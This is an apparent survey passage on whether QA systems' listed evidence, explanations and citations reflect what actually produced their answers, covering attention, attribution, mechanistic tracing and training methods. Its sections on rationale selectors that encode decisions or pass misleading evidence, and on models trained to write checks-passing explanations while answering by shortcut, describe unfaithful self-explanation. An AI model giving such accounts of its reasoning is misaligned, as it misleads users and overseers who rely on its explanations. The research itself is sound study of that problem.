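When the question and documents were all in English, the model failed only the first sub-question for 7% of the full questions it had answered correctly. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the average rose to 12% for English questions, 25% for Arabic and 33% for Chinese. The model failed only the second sub-question for 5% or less in every case. The test's design partly explains this gap, because the model had already produced the answer to the second sub-question when it got the full question right.

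Meng and colleagues then measured how much each document contributed to the correct answer. They erased one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and added up the changes for each document. The first document's share is

share = first document's total / (first document's total + second document's total).

For English questions where the model failed the first sub-question, this share was still at least a third. In most language combinations, it was higher than when the model answered everything correctly.

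A share of a third doesn't show that the model extracted the name Shirley Temple, since erasing any part of a document might disturb the answer. But the filtering had already shown that the models needed both documents, at least in English. The researchers also inserted distractors between the two documents in cases where the model had failed a sub-question. Distractors similar in topic to the first document lowered F1 more than random ones did, as expected if the model was using that document's content.

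A failed sub-question doesn't prove that the system ignored the corresponding sentence. The sub-question is a new input, so the model may process the document differently. The sub-question also requires the model to write a name that it doesn't have to write when answering the full question. A model might have enough information about the actress to pick out the right document and still give the wrong name.

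Some failures may also be language problems. Meng and colleagues found that answers in the wrong language became more common for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions when the documents were in other languages. A model that replies "Shirley Temple" in Latin letters to a Chinese question has identified the right person, but would probably be marked wrong against the Chinese gold answer.

Answering both sub-questions correctly doesn't prove that a model took the intermediate step either. Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly for up to 18% of the full questions it got wrong. It could find each fact when asked but didn't combine them. When the researchers gave it the sub-questions one at a time and then showed it its own answers, its F1 on these cases rose from 7.16 to 39.77.

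### Attention to the gold sentences

Measurements inside a model don't require a second question. Each attention layer in a language model has several components called heads, each with its own weights for how much information to take from each token.

In *SELFELICIT*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) compared these weights with HotpotQA's gold sentences. They recorded the attention just before a model produced the first token of its answer. They then scored each sentence in the text by averaging the weights over its tokens and over all heads in the last half of the model's layers, without training the model to select evidence.

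Agreement with the gold labels was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gold sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen other sentence. Random scores would give 50%. On HotpotQA, models from the Llama and Qwen families reached between 85% and 91%. In a separate comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, the last half of the layers gave 91.55% and the first half gave 70.38%.

This is close agreement for a score that comes directly from the model's computation. Some of it could reflect sentence position, since HotpotQA's supporting facts often come first in their passage. The deeper layers favoured the gold sentences even when the model answered incorrectly, which is more important for judging explanations.

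In one example, the model had to name the South Australian city that contains the cricketer Walter Giffen's home suburb. According to the text, Giffen was born in Norwood, and Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. The model answered "Norwood", the bridge entity, although it gave high attention to the sentence about Adelaide. A model can evidently give high attention to a sentence without using it correctly.

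Liu and colleagues next put text markers around every sentence that scored at least half as high as the top one, told the model that these sentences were important, and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B's exact match on HotpotQA rose from 58.9 to 68.5, compared with 60.7 when they marked the entire text as important. The Giffen answer changed to "Adelaide". The selected sentences are clearly useful to the model, but because this experiment changed the prompt and produced a new answer, it doesn't establish that attention to those sentences caused the original answer.

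Attention weights have other limits as evidence of what a model uses. A head can give a token a high weight even if the token's vector contains little that affects the answer, and later layers may not use what the head passes on. The vectors for one sentence may also carry information from another, as in HotpotQA's original reader. In the ERASER experiments, removing the words with the most attention lowered a model's confidence barely more than removing random words did.

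Even if attention perfectly measured which sentences a model used, high scores for both gold sentences wouldn't show that the model had used one to find the other, because it could attend to both while handling the two facts separately.

### Predicting the effect of edited passages

Attribution methods try to measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tested whether people can learn anything reliable about a QA model from these measurements. If a method rates a word as important, changing what the text says there should tend to change the model's answer.

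In one yes/no example, researchers asked a reader built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, whether two films were both documentaries. The reader correctly answered "yes", and two attribution methods gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions. A person who saw those scores would probably think the reader had compared the two films. But when the researchers changed one or both instances of "documentary" to "romance", the reader still answered "yes" every time.

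The researchers made three new versions of each of 50 yes/no questions. The four versions, including the original, did not all have the same correct answer, so a reader that compared the two facts should have changed its answer at least once. On about half of the questions, it gave the same answer to all four. Both facts would be on the gold list for such a question, and a reader could identify them perfectly while ignoring their content.

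For 50 bridge questions, the researchers added a sentence that gave a false answer to the main part of the question. In one version of the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, they added that Robert Lewandowski was voted the World's Best Striker in 1992. They made two versions of each question and recorded whether the reader changed its answer. A reader that had identified the father should not have changed its answer.

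They then tried to predict these results using only the attribution scores on the original text. For yes/no questions, they summed the importance of the words being compared. For bridge questions, they calculated the share of the question's total importance that fell on its main part, since a reader that relied mostly on that part should be easier to fool. They used a simple cutoff to turn each number into a prediction.

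Their own attribution method starts from attention but also measures its effect on the output. If a link between two words has attention weight A, and F is the model's output for its answer, the link's score is

score = A × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂A evaluated at αA) dα.

The integral averages how sensitive the output is to the link as the attention in that layer rises from zero to its normal strength. A link with a large attention weight can therefore have a score near zero. The researchers compute the scores one layer at a time and add them over all layers and heads, which gives one score for each pair of words.

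| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions, % predicted correctly | Bridge questions, % predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always choosing the more common outcome | 52 | 56 |
| The reader's confidence in its answer | 64 | 66 |
| Best method that scores single words | 72 | 76 |
| The researchers' method, which scores pairs of words | 84 | 78 |

The attribution scores contain information about how the reader will behave. Scoring pairs seems to help on comparison questions, but its two-point advantage on bridge questions amounts to one question out of 50. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each cutoff to give the best result on the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

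This test has an advantage over deleting sentences because the edited passages are still complete and readable. It also tests whether the reader model responds to a sentence's content, while deletion only tests whether it relies on the sentence being present. Ye and colleagues found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer, which the attribution methods couldn't reveal. An explanation that lists sentences wouldn't reveal this influence either.

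### Following the bridge entity inside a model

The experiments so far don't locate the intermediate step in the model's computation. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, located it in a very small three-layer model with one attention head per layer. The model's input contained five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C", mixed together, followed by the start of one chain, and the model had to give that chain's end.

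For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five ends. It could tell an end from a bridge, because a bridge also appears as the start of another pair, but it didn't connect the ends to their starting points. This resembles a HotpotQA reader that picks any answer of the right type. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly, eventually to nearly 100%. By then it worked in three stages:

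1. In the first layer, the second item of each pair stores a copy of the first, so B stores A and C stores B.
2. In the second layer, the position with the question's starting item, A, finds the item that stores A and copies it. That item is B, the bridge.
3. In the third layer, the same position uses B to find the item that stores B, which is the answer, C.

This is the step that a list of supporting sentences suggests, though the model was built for the purpose. Guo and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on short texts with invented names. Adding one unrelated chain cut the probability it gave to the correct answer by about half, roughly what would happen if it guessed between the ends of the two chains. After further training on 1,000 examples with one unrelated chain, it also did well with up to five chains in the text. The researchers infer that it had switched from guessing to the staged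 method. That is plausible, but their evidence for Llama comes from its outputs, not from tracing the steps inside it.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, provide more direct evidence from an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B. They are a different group from the SelfElicit researchers, and they wanted to improve document search. One of their questions is "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" The bridge entity is Pope John XXIII, whom the question describes but doesn't name.

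They looked for attention heads that move information from mentions of the bridge entity to the words in the question that describe it. For each head, they calculated

share = size of the head's output that comes from the entity's mentions / size of its total output.

This takes into account what the head moves as well as its attention weights. They used automatically written test questions to select the eight heads, out of 1,152, that best identified the described entity. All eight were in layers 18 to 22 of the model's 36.

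The researchers then disabled these heads by replacing their outputs with an average value. They used 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with two gold passages and four distractors, and compared the original questions with versions that named the bridge entity. If the heads help identify the entity, disabling them should lower accuracy more when the question only describes the entity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

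| Heads disabled | Bridge entity described | Bridge entity named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1 | 62.5 |
| The eight selected heads | 19.7 | 53.6 |
| The eight heads, only at the words of the description | 27.0 | not tested |
| The eight heads, only at the same number of other words | 37.2 | not tested |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 36.1 to 38.1 | 59.5 to 61.2 |

Disabling the eight heads lowered the score by 20.4 points when the question described the bridge entity and by 8.9 points when the question named it. The difference of 11.5 points is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 19.1). In the other controls, most of the drop came from disabling the heads at the words of the description, and disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. Together, these results are good evidence that Qwen3-4B often identifies the bridge entity from the text and needs it for the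 answer.

The result also shows a weakness in measuring attention only at the start of the answer, as SelfElicit does. When Liu, Tang and colleagues used every word of a three-hop question, the second bridge entity was among the heads' five highest-scoring candidates 85.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% when they used only the question's last token. Much of the intermediate work had apparently happened earlier, at the words that describe each entity. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, likewise measured attention from the words of the question, in a related Qwen model built for search. The heads that attended most to bridging clues were mainly in the model's middle and later layers, but this is only a correlation.

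Qwen3-4B still got 19.7% of the questions right with the eight heads disabled. It may have used other heads, memorized facts, or a shortcut that didn't need the bridge entity. The experiment's results are averages over many questions, so they can't show that the model took the intermediate step for any one answer. The researchers also didn't ask the model to list its supporting sentences, so the results don't show whether such a list would match what these heads did.

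Finding the bridge entity inside a model doesn't show where the model got it, either. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, asked two much larger models two-hop questions with no supporting text, such as what the capital of Rod Laver's country is. They found heads that help carry the bridge entity, Australia, to the final answer. When a model answered questions correctly in English but not in another language, strengthening these heads corrected up to 51.7% of the failures. A model can evidently take the right intermediate step from memory alone. If it does, a sentence stating the same fact would justify the answer without having contributed to it.

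Liu, Tang and colleagues edited 300 passages to test whether their heads respond to the text. When they changed a passage so that the description applied to an invented name, that name became the heads' top candidate in 25% of cases. When they gave the invented name to a different entity in the passage, it came top in only 3%. The heads clearly respond to the text, since the model couldn't have remembered an invented name. But in three-quarters of the edited passages, they ranked some other entity above the one the text described.

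## Systems built to tie the answer to its sentences

The answer from HotpotQA's original reader need not depend on the sentences it lists as supporting facts. Later researchers tried to make the answer depend on them. Some systems select sentences and answer from those alone, some generate the evidence before the answer, and some are trained on texts with evidence removed so that they learn not to answer without it.

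### Answering from selected sentences

Select and Forget, described earlier, discards unselected sentences only after its layers have mixed information across the text. Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, discarded them before the reader starts. Their system, Quark, has three stages, each with its own trained copy of BERT:

1. A scorer rates each sentence's relevance to the question. It sees the sentence's whole paragraph but never two paragraphs at once.
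2. The reader gets the highest-scoring sentences, plus the title and first sentence of each paragraph they come from, up to 508 word pieces including the question. It picks an answer from this text, or "yes" or "no".
3. A second scorer rates every sentence in all ten paragraphs again, this time with the answer added to the question. Quark lists the highest-scoring set of sentences that comes from exactly two paragraphs.

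In the distractor setting, Quark scored 81.21 answer F1, 86.97 supporting-fact F1 and 72.26 joint F1. It did better than every earlier system based on BERT and was within a point of those using RoBERTa, a stronger language model. Restricting the reader's input evidently doesn't have to make its answers worse.

The design guarantees only that the reader in stage 2 received no text other than the selected sentences. The ten paragraphs together average 1,106 tokens, so the reader may get nearly half of that text, far more than the two or three sentences that Quark finally lists. A discarded sentence can also affect the answer indirectly, because it is part of the scorer's input when the scorer rates other sentences in the same paragraph.

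More importantly, the list that a user sees differs from the text that the reader used. Quark chooses the list in stage 3, after it has the answer, and could include a sentence that the reader never received. This is probably rare, since the first scorer's top five sentences include all the gold ones for 90% of questions. But the answer doesn't depend on the list, because it would be the same if Quark stopped after stage 2.

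Choosing sentences after the answer improves agreement with the human labels. Supporting-fact F1 rose from 85.35 with the first scorer to 86.97 with the second, which makes sense because the crowd workers also knew the answer when they marked their sentences. Choosing sentences this way is less helpful for spotting mistakes. Quark's list matched the gold list exactly for 65.9% of its correct answers and 50.9% of its incorrect ones. The published scores imply that on about 16% of all questions, Quark gave exactly the gold list but an answer that didn't match the gold answer.

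### Answering from a summary

*Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) connects the explanation and the answer more closely. One of its questions asks which novel was the basis for a film in which Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa. The system first writes a 21-word summary, stating that Rowe plays Costa in *The Golden Compass*, which is based on *Northern Lights*. A separate reader model then answers from the question and the summary. Unlike Quark, this system shows the user exactly the text that its reader model received.

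The researchers wanted summaries because gold supporting sentences often make little sense by themselves. Crowd workers judged that the gold sentences alone were enough to answer 72% of a sample of questions, compared with 90% for the human-written derivations from *R4C*. When the researchers inspected the insufficient cases, they found that the gold sentences always contained the answer but depended on missing information, such as who "his" referred to. So even a perfect supporting-fact F1 doesn't guarantee that a person can confirm the answer from the listed sentences alone.

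The summarizer was trained on 2,379 derivations and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a reward. The reward was higher for summaries that were short and readable and led the reader to the right answer. It was zero if the summary didn't contain the correct answer.

The reader's F1 was 67.6 with these summaries and 69.4 with sentences copied from the text, both higher than the 64.2 it reached with the unshortened paragraphs. Crowd workers also judged whether the explanation was enough to answer from for 200 questions. The table shows how often the reader was right, counting an F1 above 0.5 as correct.

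| Explanation | Right answers when it was sufficient | Right answers when it was insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied sentences | 124 of 140 | 27 of 60 |
| Summary | 128 of 145 | 17 of 55 |

When the explanation was insufficient, the reader still answered correctly 45% of the time from copied sentences and 31% from summaries. Inoue and colleagues attribute this to disconnected reasoning and suggest that a short summary leaves fewer clues for guessing. Some of the copied explanations may have failed only to show what a pronoun referred to, which a reader could often guess. The reader may also have learned some answers in training. Whatever the cause, the reader didn't always need a complete explanation, even though it saw nothing else.

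A summary can also introduce errors that copied sentences can't. One summary gave 1996 as the release year of a game called Icehouse pieces, when the correct year is 1987. Such a summary is an accurate record of what the reader was given, but not of what the source says.

### When the selector has already decided

In both systems, an earlier component processes much more text than the reader does. It could compute the answer itself and pass on text that leads the reader to the same answer. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in text classifiers that select some words and then make a prediction from them.

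Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how selected words can determine a system's answer without explaining it. Suppose an ordinary classifier reads a whole film review and decides whether it is positive. A selector then passes on the first word of the review if the decision was positive, or the first two words if it was negative. A second classifier, which receives only the selected words, can recover the decision by counting them. The words explain nothing about how the system judged the review.

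This trick would be easy to notice, so the researchers also describe a disguised version that passes on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the decision. The explanation then looks sensible, although the decision still came from a model that had read everything. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simpler example, a system that selects only "very" whenever a review contains "very good", even though it relied on "good".

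Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether selections from real systems contain signals of this kind. They trained another model to guess each system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible labels, it scored 69.1 for one system and 54.2 for another whose selector and predictor were trained separately, compared with 50 for random guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems used the positions.

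A hidden code is not the main concern for question-answering systems like these. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, assumes that such codes arise when the selector and predictor train together, because the predictor can learn to decode the selector's choices. But Quark's scorers learn from human labels, and Inoue and colleagues kept the reader fixed while they trained the summarizer. Quark does arrange paragraphs by their best sentence, and Groeneveld and colleagues note that the reader could exploit this order as an extra signal.

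Holvoet proposes a way to measure the problem, using a second predictor that has never trained with the selector:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of the original predictor − accuracy of the separate predictor,

with both working from the same selected text. A large gap suggests that the selection contains a code that only the original predictor can read.

The measure would miss what Jacovi and Goldberg call a dominant selector, which makes the decision for one reason and passes on text that supports that decision for a different reason. In their example, a film review mentions the history of Iran and disappointment that the film is so short. A selector could base its decision on the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". Any predictor would probably make the same decision from that word, so the two accuracies would be about the same.

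This is more of a concern for multi-hop questions. A selector could pick Malfunkshun by matching phrases, then pass the reader sentences in which it is the only plausible band. *Summarize-then-Answer* encourages something similar because a summary gets no reward unless it contains the correct answer. The Charlie Rowe summary mentions only one novel, so the reader could answer correctly using just the word "novel" from the question. Quark's reader gets more text, which leaves it more to work out, but also means that a user learns less from knowing the reader was given only the selected text.

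Inoue and colleagues propose a change that would make this problem worse. Of 30 insufficient summaries they examined, 13 didn't contain the answer, so they suggest having the reader model produce candidate answers from the full paragraphs before the summarizer starts. The summaries would probably improve, but the explanation would then follow an answer the system had already considered.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Zheng and colleagues think people need to understand how the selector makes its choices, and their experiments suggest this is difficult. When they replaced a single word in a film review with a near-synonym and the prediction stayed the same, the selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for one system and 22.6% for another. Graduate students who tried to match the selections to the original and altered sentences were right 45 times out of 80, about what guessing would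 give.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend making the prediction first, then selecting evidence for it and verifying the selection. This avoids suggesting that the evidence came first. Quark's last stage also selects evidence for an existing answer, but it doesn't check whether the reader would give that answer from the selected sentences.

### Writing the evidence before the answer

A generative model writes its output one token at a time, and each token can depend on those before it. *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses this by having the model write the evidence before the answer. Its model, Path-FiD, extends fusion-in-decoder (FiD), which encodes each passage separately with the question and then writes an answer while attending to all of them. Path-FiD adds a numbered marker before every sentence in the input. It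 then writes the title of one passage and the markers of its supporting sentences, the same for a second passage, and finally the answer.

For the Malfunkshun question, the ideal output would be the title "Mother Love Bone" with markers for its first, third and fourth sentences, then the title "Return to Olympus" with markers for its first two sentences, and finally the answer, "Malfunkshun". The answer can depend on these titles and markers, but it doesn't have to, because the model still has access to all ten passages. The markers contain only sentence numbers, so the model must go back to the encoded passages to write "Malfunkshun", and it can use sentences it hasn't named.

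Path-FiD raised exact match on HotpotQA from 64.4 to 65.8 and had a supporting-fact F1 of 85.7. Yavuz and colleagues also measured what they call faithfulness, which is how often the answer appears in the text the model cited. The answer appeared in the cited sentences 90.3% of the time and in the cited passages 96.4% of the time. An extended version that encodes passages in pairs reached 94.3% for sentences, with an exact match of 72.7.

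Like Schuff and colleagues' LocA, these percentages measure where the answer can be found, not what the model used to produce it. The answer appeared in the gold sentences for 92.1% of Path-FiD's outputs and 90.8% of FiD's, although FiD names no evidence. The figures are therefore high mostly because correct answers tend to be in gold sentences. Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could score perfectly by always choosing an answer inside its named sentences, and they call their method a step in the right direction rather than a complete solution.

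The answer may also influence the evidence. During training, Path-FiD learned to identify the supporting sentences in the second passage sooner than their place in the output would suggest. The researchers suggest that the answer gave stronger feedback there, since most answers are in that passage's supporting sentences. A model does not necessarily determine the parts of its output in the order it writes them.

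SeqGraph, the system in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, writes the same kind of output but also uses links between passages. When a passage mentions an entity with a Wikipedia hyperlink to another supplied passage, a graph neural network passes information between the two. SeqGraph's answers appeared in the named text 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more often than Path-FiD's.

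The SeqGraph paper also applies the DiRe probe, on which a lower score means less of the performance could come from disconnected reasoning. The table shows answer F1 for the larger version of each system. The FiD and Path-FiD figures come from the paper's reruns of those systems.

| System | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, DiRe probe | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD | 79.39 | 53.5 | 46.66 |
| Path-FiD | 79.00 | 48.8 | 53.86 |
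| SeqGraph | 81.62 | 45.7 | 56.88 |

For the smaller versions, the probe scores were 51.1 for FiD, 45.5 for Path-FiD and 44.7 for SeqGraph. Writing the evidence first lowered the probe score by about five points in both sizes, and the graph lowered it further. The ordinary scores were higher than the probe scores by roughly 26 points for FiD, 30 for Path-FiD and 36 for SeqGraph. These gaps are better evidence of a connection between the facts than the answer-location figures, because the probe changes the input.

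But Path-FiD and SeqGraph learned always to name two passages, so when a gold paragraph is missing, they have to name a distractor before answering. The drop could instead come from the distractor's title leading them to a wrong answer. That would suggest that the answer depends on the written evidence, but not that the model normally uses one fact to find the other. A more direct test would keep the text unchanged, force the model to write a different title or marker, and check whether its answer changes.

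SeqGraph's graph may also make HotpotQA artificially easier. Yang and colleagues chose the paragraph pairs for bridge questions by following hyperlinks, and SeqGraph receives links of the same kind. A link between two of the ten passages is a strong clue that they are the chosen pair, regardless of the question.

The accuracy gains from writing sentence markers look small. In the SeqGraph team's reruns, the larger Path-FiD did slightly worse than FiD on HotpotQA, so Yavuz and colleagues' improvement didn't carry over. On MuSiQue, where the output includes the intermediate answers instead of sentence markers, the larger Path-FiD gained about seven points. This may be because the model can use an intermediate answer such as "Belfast" in the next step.

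One example shows that a model can still answer correctly while writing out the wrong evidence, or the reverse. The question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964, and the gold answer is the Dewey Lake Monster. Path-FiD answered correctly but named a passage about a different sea monster, Chessie, instead of the one on Bigfoot. SeqGraph named exactly the right passages and sentences, then answered "Bigfoot".

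### Training on incomplete evidence

Another approach changes what the model learns to do when evidence is missing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, made texts that contain the answer but not all the evidence for it. Some had only the sentence with the answer, some added irrelevant paragraphs to that sentence, and some combined one gold paragraph with a distractor. A model that answers confidently from these texts is probably taking a shortcut.

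The simplest penalty would push the model towards spreading its probability evenly over all possible answers when evidence is missing. Lee and colleagues found that this can also make it less confident when the evidence is complete. They instead gave the model a second answer output and trained it to guess from the incomplete texts. On those texts, the added loss is

loss = guesser's error − λ × D(guesser, main output),

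where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ is a small weight. Minimizing this loss makes the guesser good at shortcuts and rewards the main output for disagreeing with it.

The model also trained on sentences it had identified as evidence itself, without human sentence labels. The method started with the sentence containing the answer, then repeatedly added whichever sentence did most to raise the model's confidence when included and lower it when removed. On the training set, the selections contained 87% of the gold sentences, and 61% of the selected sentences were gold.

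The researchers measured answer F1 on the ordinary development set and on a challenge set of 1,653 questions that a single-paragraph reader had got completely wrong.

| Training | All questions | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence training | 66.42 | 40.75 |
| Incomplete texts only | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| Incomplete texts and selected evidence | 70.21 | 44.57 |

The full method gained almost four points on both sets, but training on incomplete texts hardly helped on the challenge set until the researchers added the selected evidence. Practice in finding and using good evidence seems to have mattered more on that set than the penalty for answering without it.

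Lee and colleagues' model scored 32.61 when tested on one paragraph at a time, compared with 68.65 for the single-paragraph reader. They take this as a sign that the model had stopped using shortcuts. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar format, since their model was trained on pairs of paragraphs and the other on single ones. The penalty also treats every incomplete text as inadequate, although Min and colleagues judged that many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph.

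*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* presents a more direct version, called REAL, for models that judge whether a text supports or refutes a claim. Each training claim appears once with the full text, where the model must give the correct verdict and name the evidence, and once with the gold evidence removed, where it must reply that there isn't enough information. The researchers also had three language models search for evidence sentences that the human annotators had missed, and added those that at least two models identified, so that removing the gold evidence wouldn't leave other evidence behind.

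They tested the models by deleting the sentences each model had cited and asking again. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER and Climate-FEVER; only FEVER provided training claims. "Accuracy lost" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses after the first deletion. A model that depends on its cited evidence should lose nearly all its accuracy.

| Training | FEVER accuracy | FEVER accuracy lost | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Climate-FEVER accuracy lost |
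| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 83.08 | 43.79% | 69.35 | 37.14% |
| Full texts only | 96.18 | 10.75% | 84.45 | 3.92% |
| REAL | 95.66 | 99.06% | 74.86 | 95.58% |

Training on full texts made the model much better at naming the gold evidence, raising its sentence F1 on FEVER from 62.17 to 79.99, but its verdicts became less dependent on the sentences it named. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn to name the right sentences without relying on them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the full-text training had no examples where the correct answer was "not enough information".

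The researchers say that REAL's stronger dependence on evidence doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true compared with the original model, but on Climate-FEVER, REAL scored almost ten points lower than training on full texts. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other.

REAL's results don't fully establish that the verdict comes from the evidence, either. The model could check whether a relevant sentence is present and then give a verdict from memory. It would still pass the deletion test, because it would decline to answer when the sentence was gone. A better test would be to change the evidence to state the opposite, much as Ye and colleagues edited their passages.

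### Rewarding consistent explanations

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue without removing any evidence. Their method, CRAFT, has a model write a plan, a list of supporting documents, its reasoning and then an answer. The model earns rewards for

- following the required format,
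- listing the gold documents, with half credit for a partly correct list,
- giving an answer that matches the gold answer, and
- passing checks by another language model, which judges whether the reasoning follows the plan and uses only listed documents, whether those documents support it, and whether the answer follows from it.

With this training, the exact match of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.47 to 64.06 on HotpotQA and from 35.83 to 53.13 on MuSiQue. The share of HotpotQA outputs that the judge considered faithful overall rose from 83.30% to 96.31%. Most of the improvement came from the simpler rewards. Without the judge's reward, exact match on HotpotQA was 62.49 and the faithfulness score was 94.81%. The method also needs a capable enough model, since the score of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) fell from 1.76 to 0.44.

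Training the model to write more than the answer seems to help. A model trained to write only the answer scored 59.80 on HotpotQA and 60.34 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 64.06 and 78.23 for the full format. It is less clear how much the document list helps. Leaving it out lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.25 points when the model also wrote a plan, and by 2.64 points when it didn't.

Despite its name, the judge's faithfulness score measures justification. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the explanation recovers the model's internal computation. A model could learn to write explanations that pass every check while finding some answers through a shortcut or from memory, and none of CRAFT's rewards would penalize it.

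## Citations by large language models on multi-hop questions

Many question-answering products now give citations with their answers. A search finds documents, and a large language model uses them to write an answer, citing by number the documents that support each statement. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Citations on a multi-hop question resemble HotpotQA's supporting facts because both point a reader to evidence, and researchers can compare both with a gold list. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both documents to confirm the date.

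HotpotQA's original reader applied a classifier to every sentence to predict the supporting facts. A language model instead writes its citations as text, one token at a time, so it can leave them out or copy them from the wrong place. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 2025 model that accepts audio, to cite the parts of a recording that it had used. Of the 120 responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

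Citations also tend to point to a whole document or paragraph instead of a sentence. Some systems add them with a separate search after the model has finished its answer. As Wallat and colleagues point out, these citations can't be faithful, because the search played no part in producing the answer. When a model writes its own citations, they could in principle identify the text it used.

### Answers the model already knows

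Large language models have usually seen Wikipedia, the source of HotpotQA's questions, in training. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a search system that scored 0.86 for correctness on HotpotQA. When the researchers removed all the documents and counted the language model's best guesses, the score was still 0.67. If the full system also got those questions right, memory alone could account for nearly four-fifths of its success.

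MuSiQue's questions are harder to answer from memory. Buchmann and Gurevych tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, with and without the paragraphs that come with each question. Its answer F1 was 75.8 with the paragraphs and 36.0 without them. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, the scores were 37.9 and 12.0. Some of the score without paragraphs comes from guessing and partial credit, since GPT-5.2 also scored 16.0 without documents on RepliQA, a dataset of newly written texts.

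These scores show that many correct citations could accompany answers the model was able to give without the documents. They don't measure how often it answered from memory, because a model that can do so may still take the answer from a document it is given.

### Which documents the citations leave out

CiteControl, a benchmark by Buchmann and Gurevych, scores citations only on questions that the model answered correctly, which they define as an answer F1 above 0.7. This separates failures to cite from failures to answer, since a model that answers a question wrongly may have no good evidence to cite.

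For the multi-hop part of the benchmark, they used 2,417 MuSiQue questions. Each model received 20 paragraphs and had to give a short answer, followed by the numbers of all the paragraphs needed to verify it. Three worked examples showed the format. The score for a question is

recall = gold paragraphs among the first k citations / all gold paragraphs,

where k is one more than the number of gold paragraphs. This limit stops a model from scoring well by citing everything. A model that answers the coup question correctly but cites only the report of the coup gets 0.5.

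The table shows seven of the 18 models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of correct answers for which the model missed at least one gold paragraph.

| Model | Year | Questions answered correctly, % | Evidence recalled, % | Correct answers with evidence missing, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 46 |
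| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 54.4 | 76.1 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 36.3 | 75.4 | 55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 63.8 | 74.2 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 36.4 | 54.3 | 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 29.6 | 49.1 | 88 |

Even GPT-5.2 gave incomplete evidence for almost a third of its correct answers, though it is a year old and newer models may do better. Llama-3.3-70B's recall of 49.1% is about what a model would get by citing only one of the two supporting paragraphs for every two-hop question. It barely beat BM25, a word-matching search method, which had a recall of 48.7% when given the question and the correct answer.

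Citing a single document is much easier than citing several. On the two CiteControl datasets where one paragraph is enough, every model with more than 3 billion parameters scored above 95%. On MuSiQue, models err mostly by citing too few paragraphs. When GPT-5.2's evidence was incomplete, it cited one paragraph too few on average, but 88.8% of the paragraphs it cited were gold.

Models usually cite the paragraph that contains the answer, but they cite the earlier paragraphs that lead to it much less often. For the coup question, this would mean citing the report of the coup and omitting the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. A reader could confirm that a coup took place in Kinshasa on that date, but would have to know already that Kinshasa is the right city.

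Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the exact words of the answer draw a model towards one paragraph and away from the others. They found some support for this in NeoQA, a dataset built on fictional news. Some of its questions ask how much time passed between events in two articles, so neither article states the answer. Most models cited more of the evidence for these questions than for NeoQA's two-hop questions, where one article does contain the answer. The larger models also had no difficulty citing the right paragraph for yes/no questions, which have no answer phrase to match.

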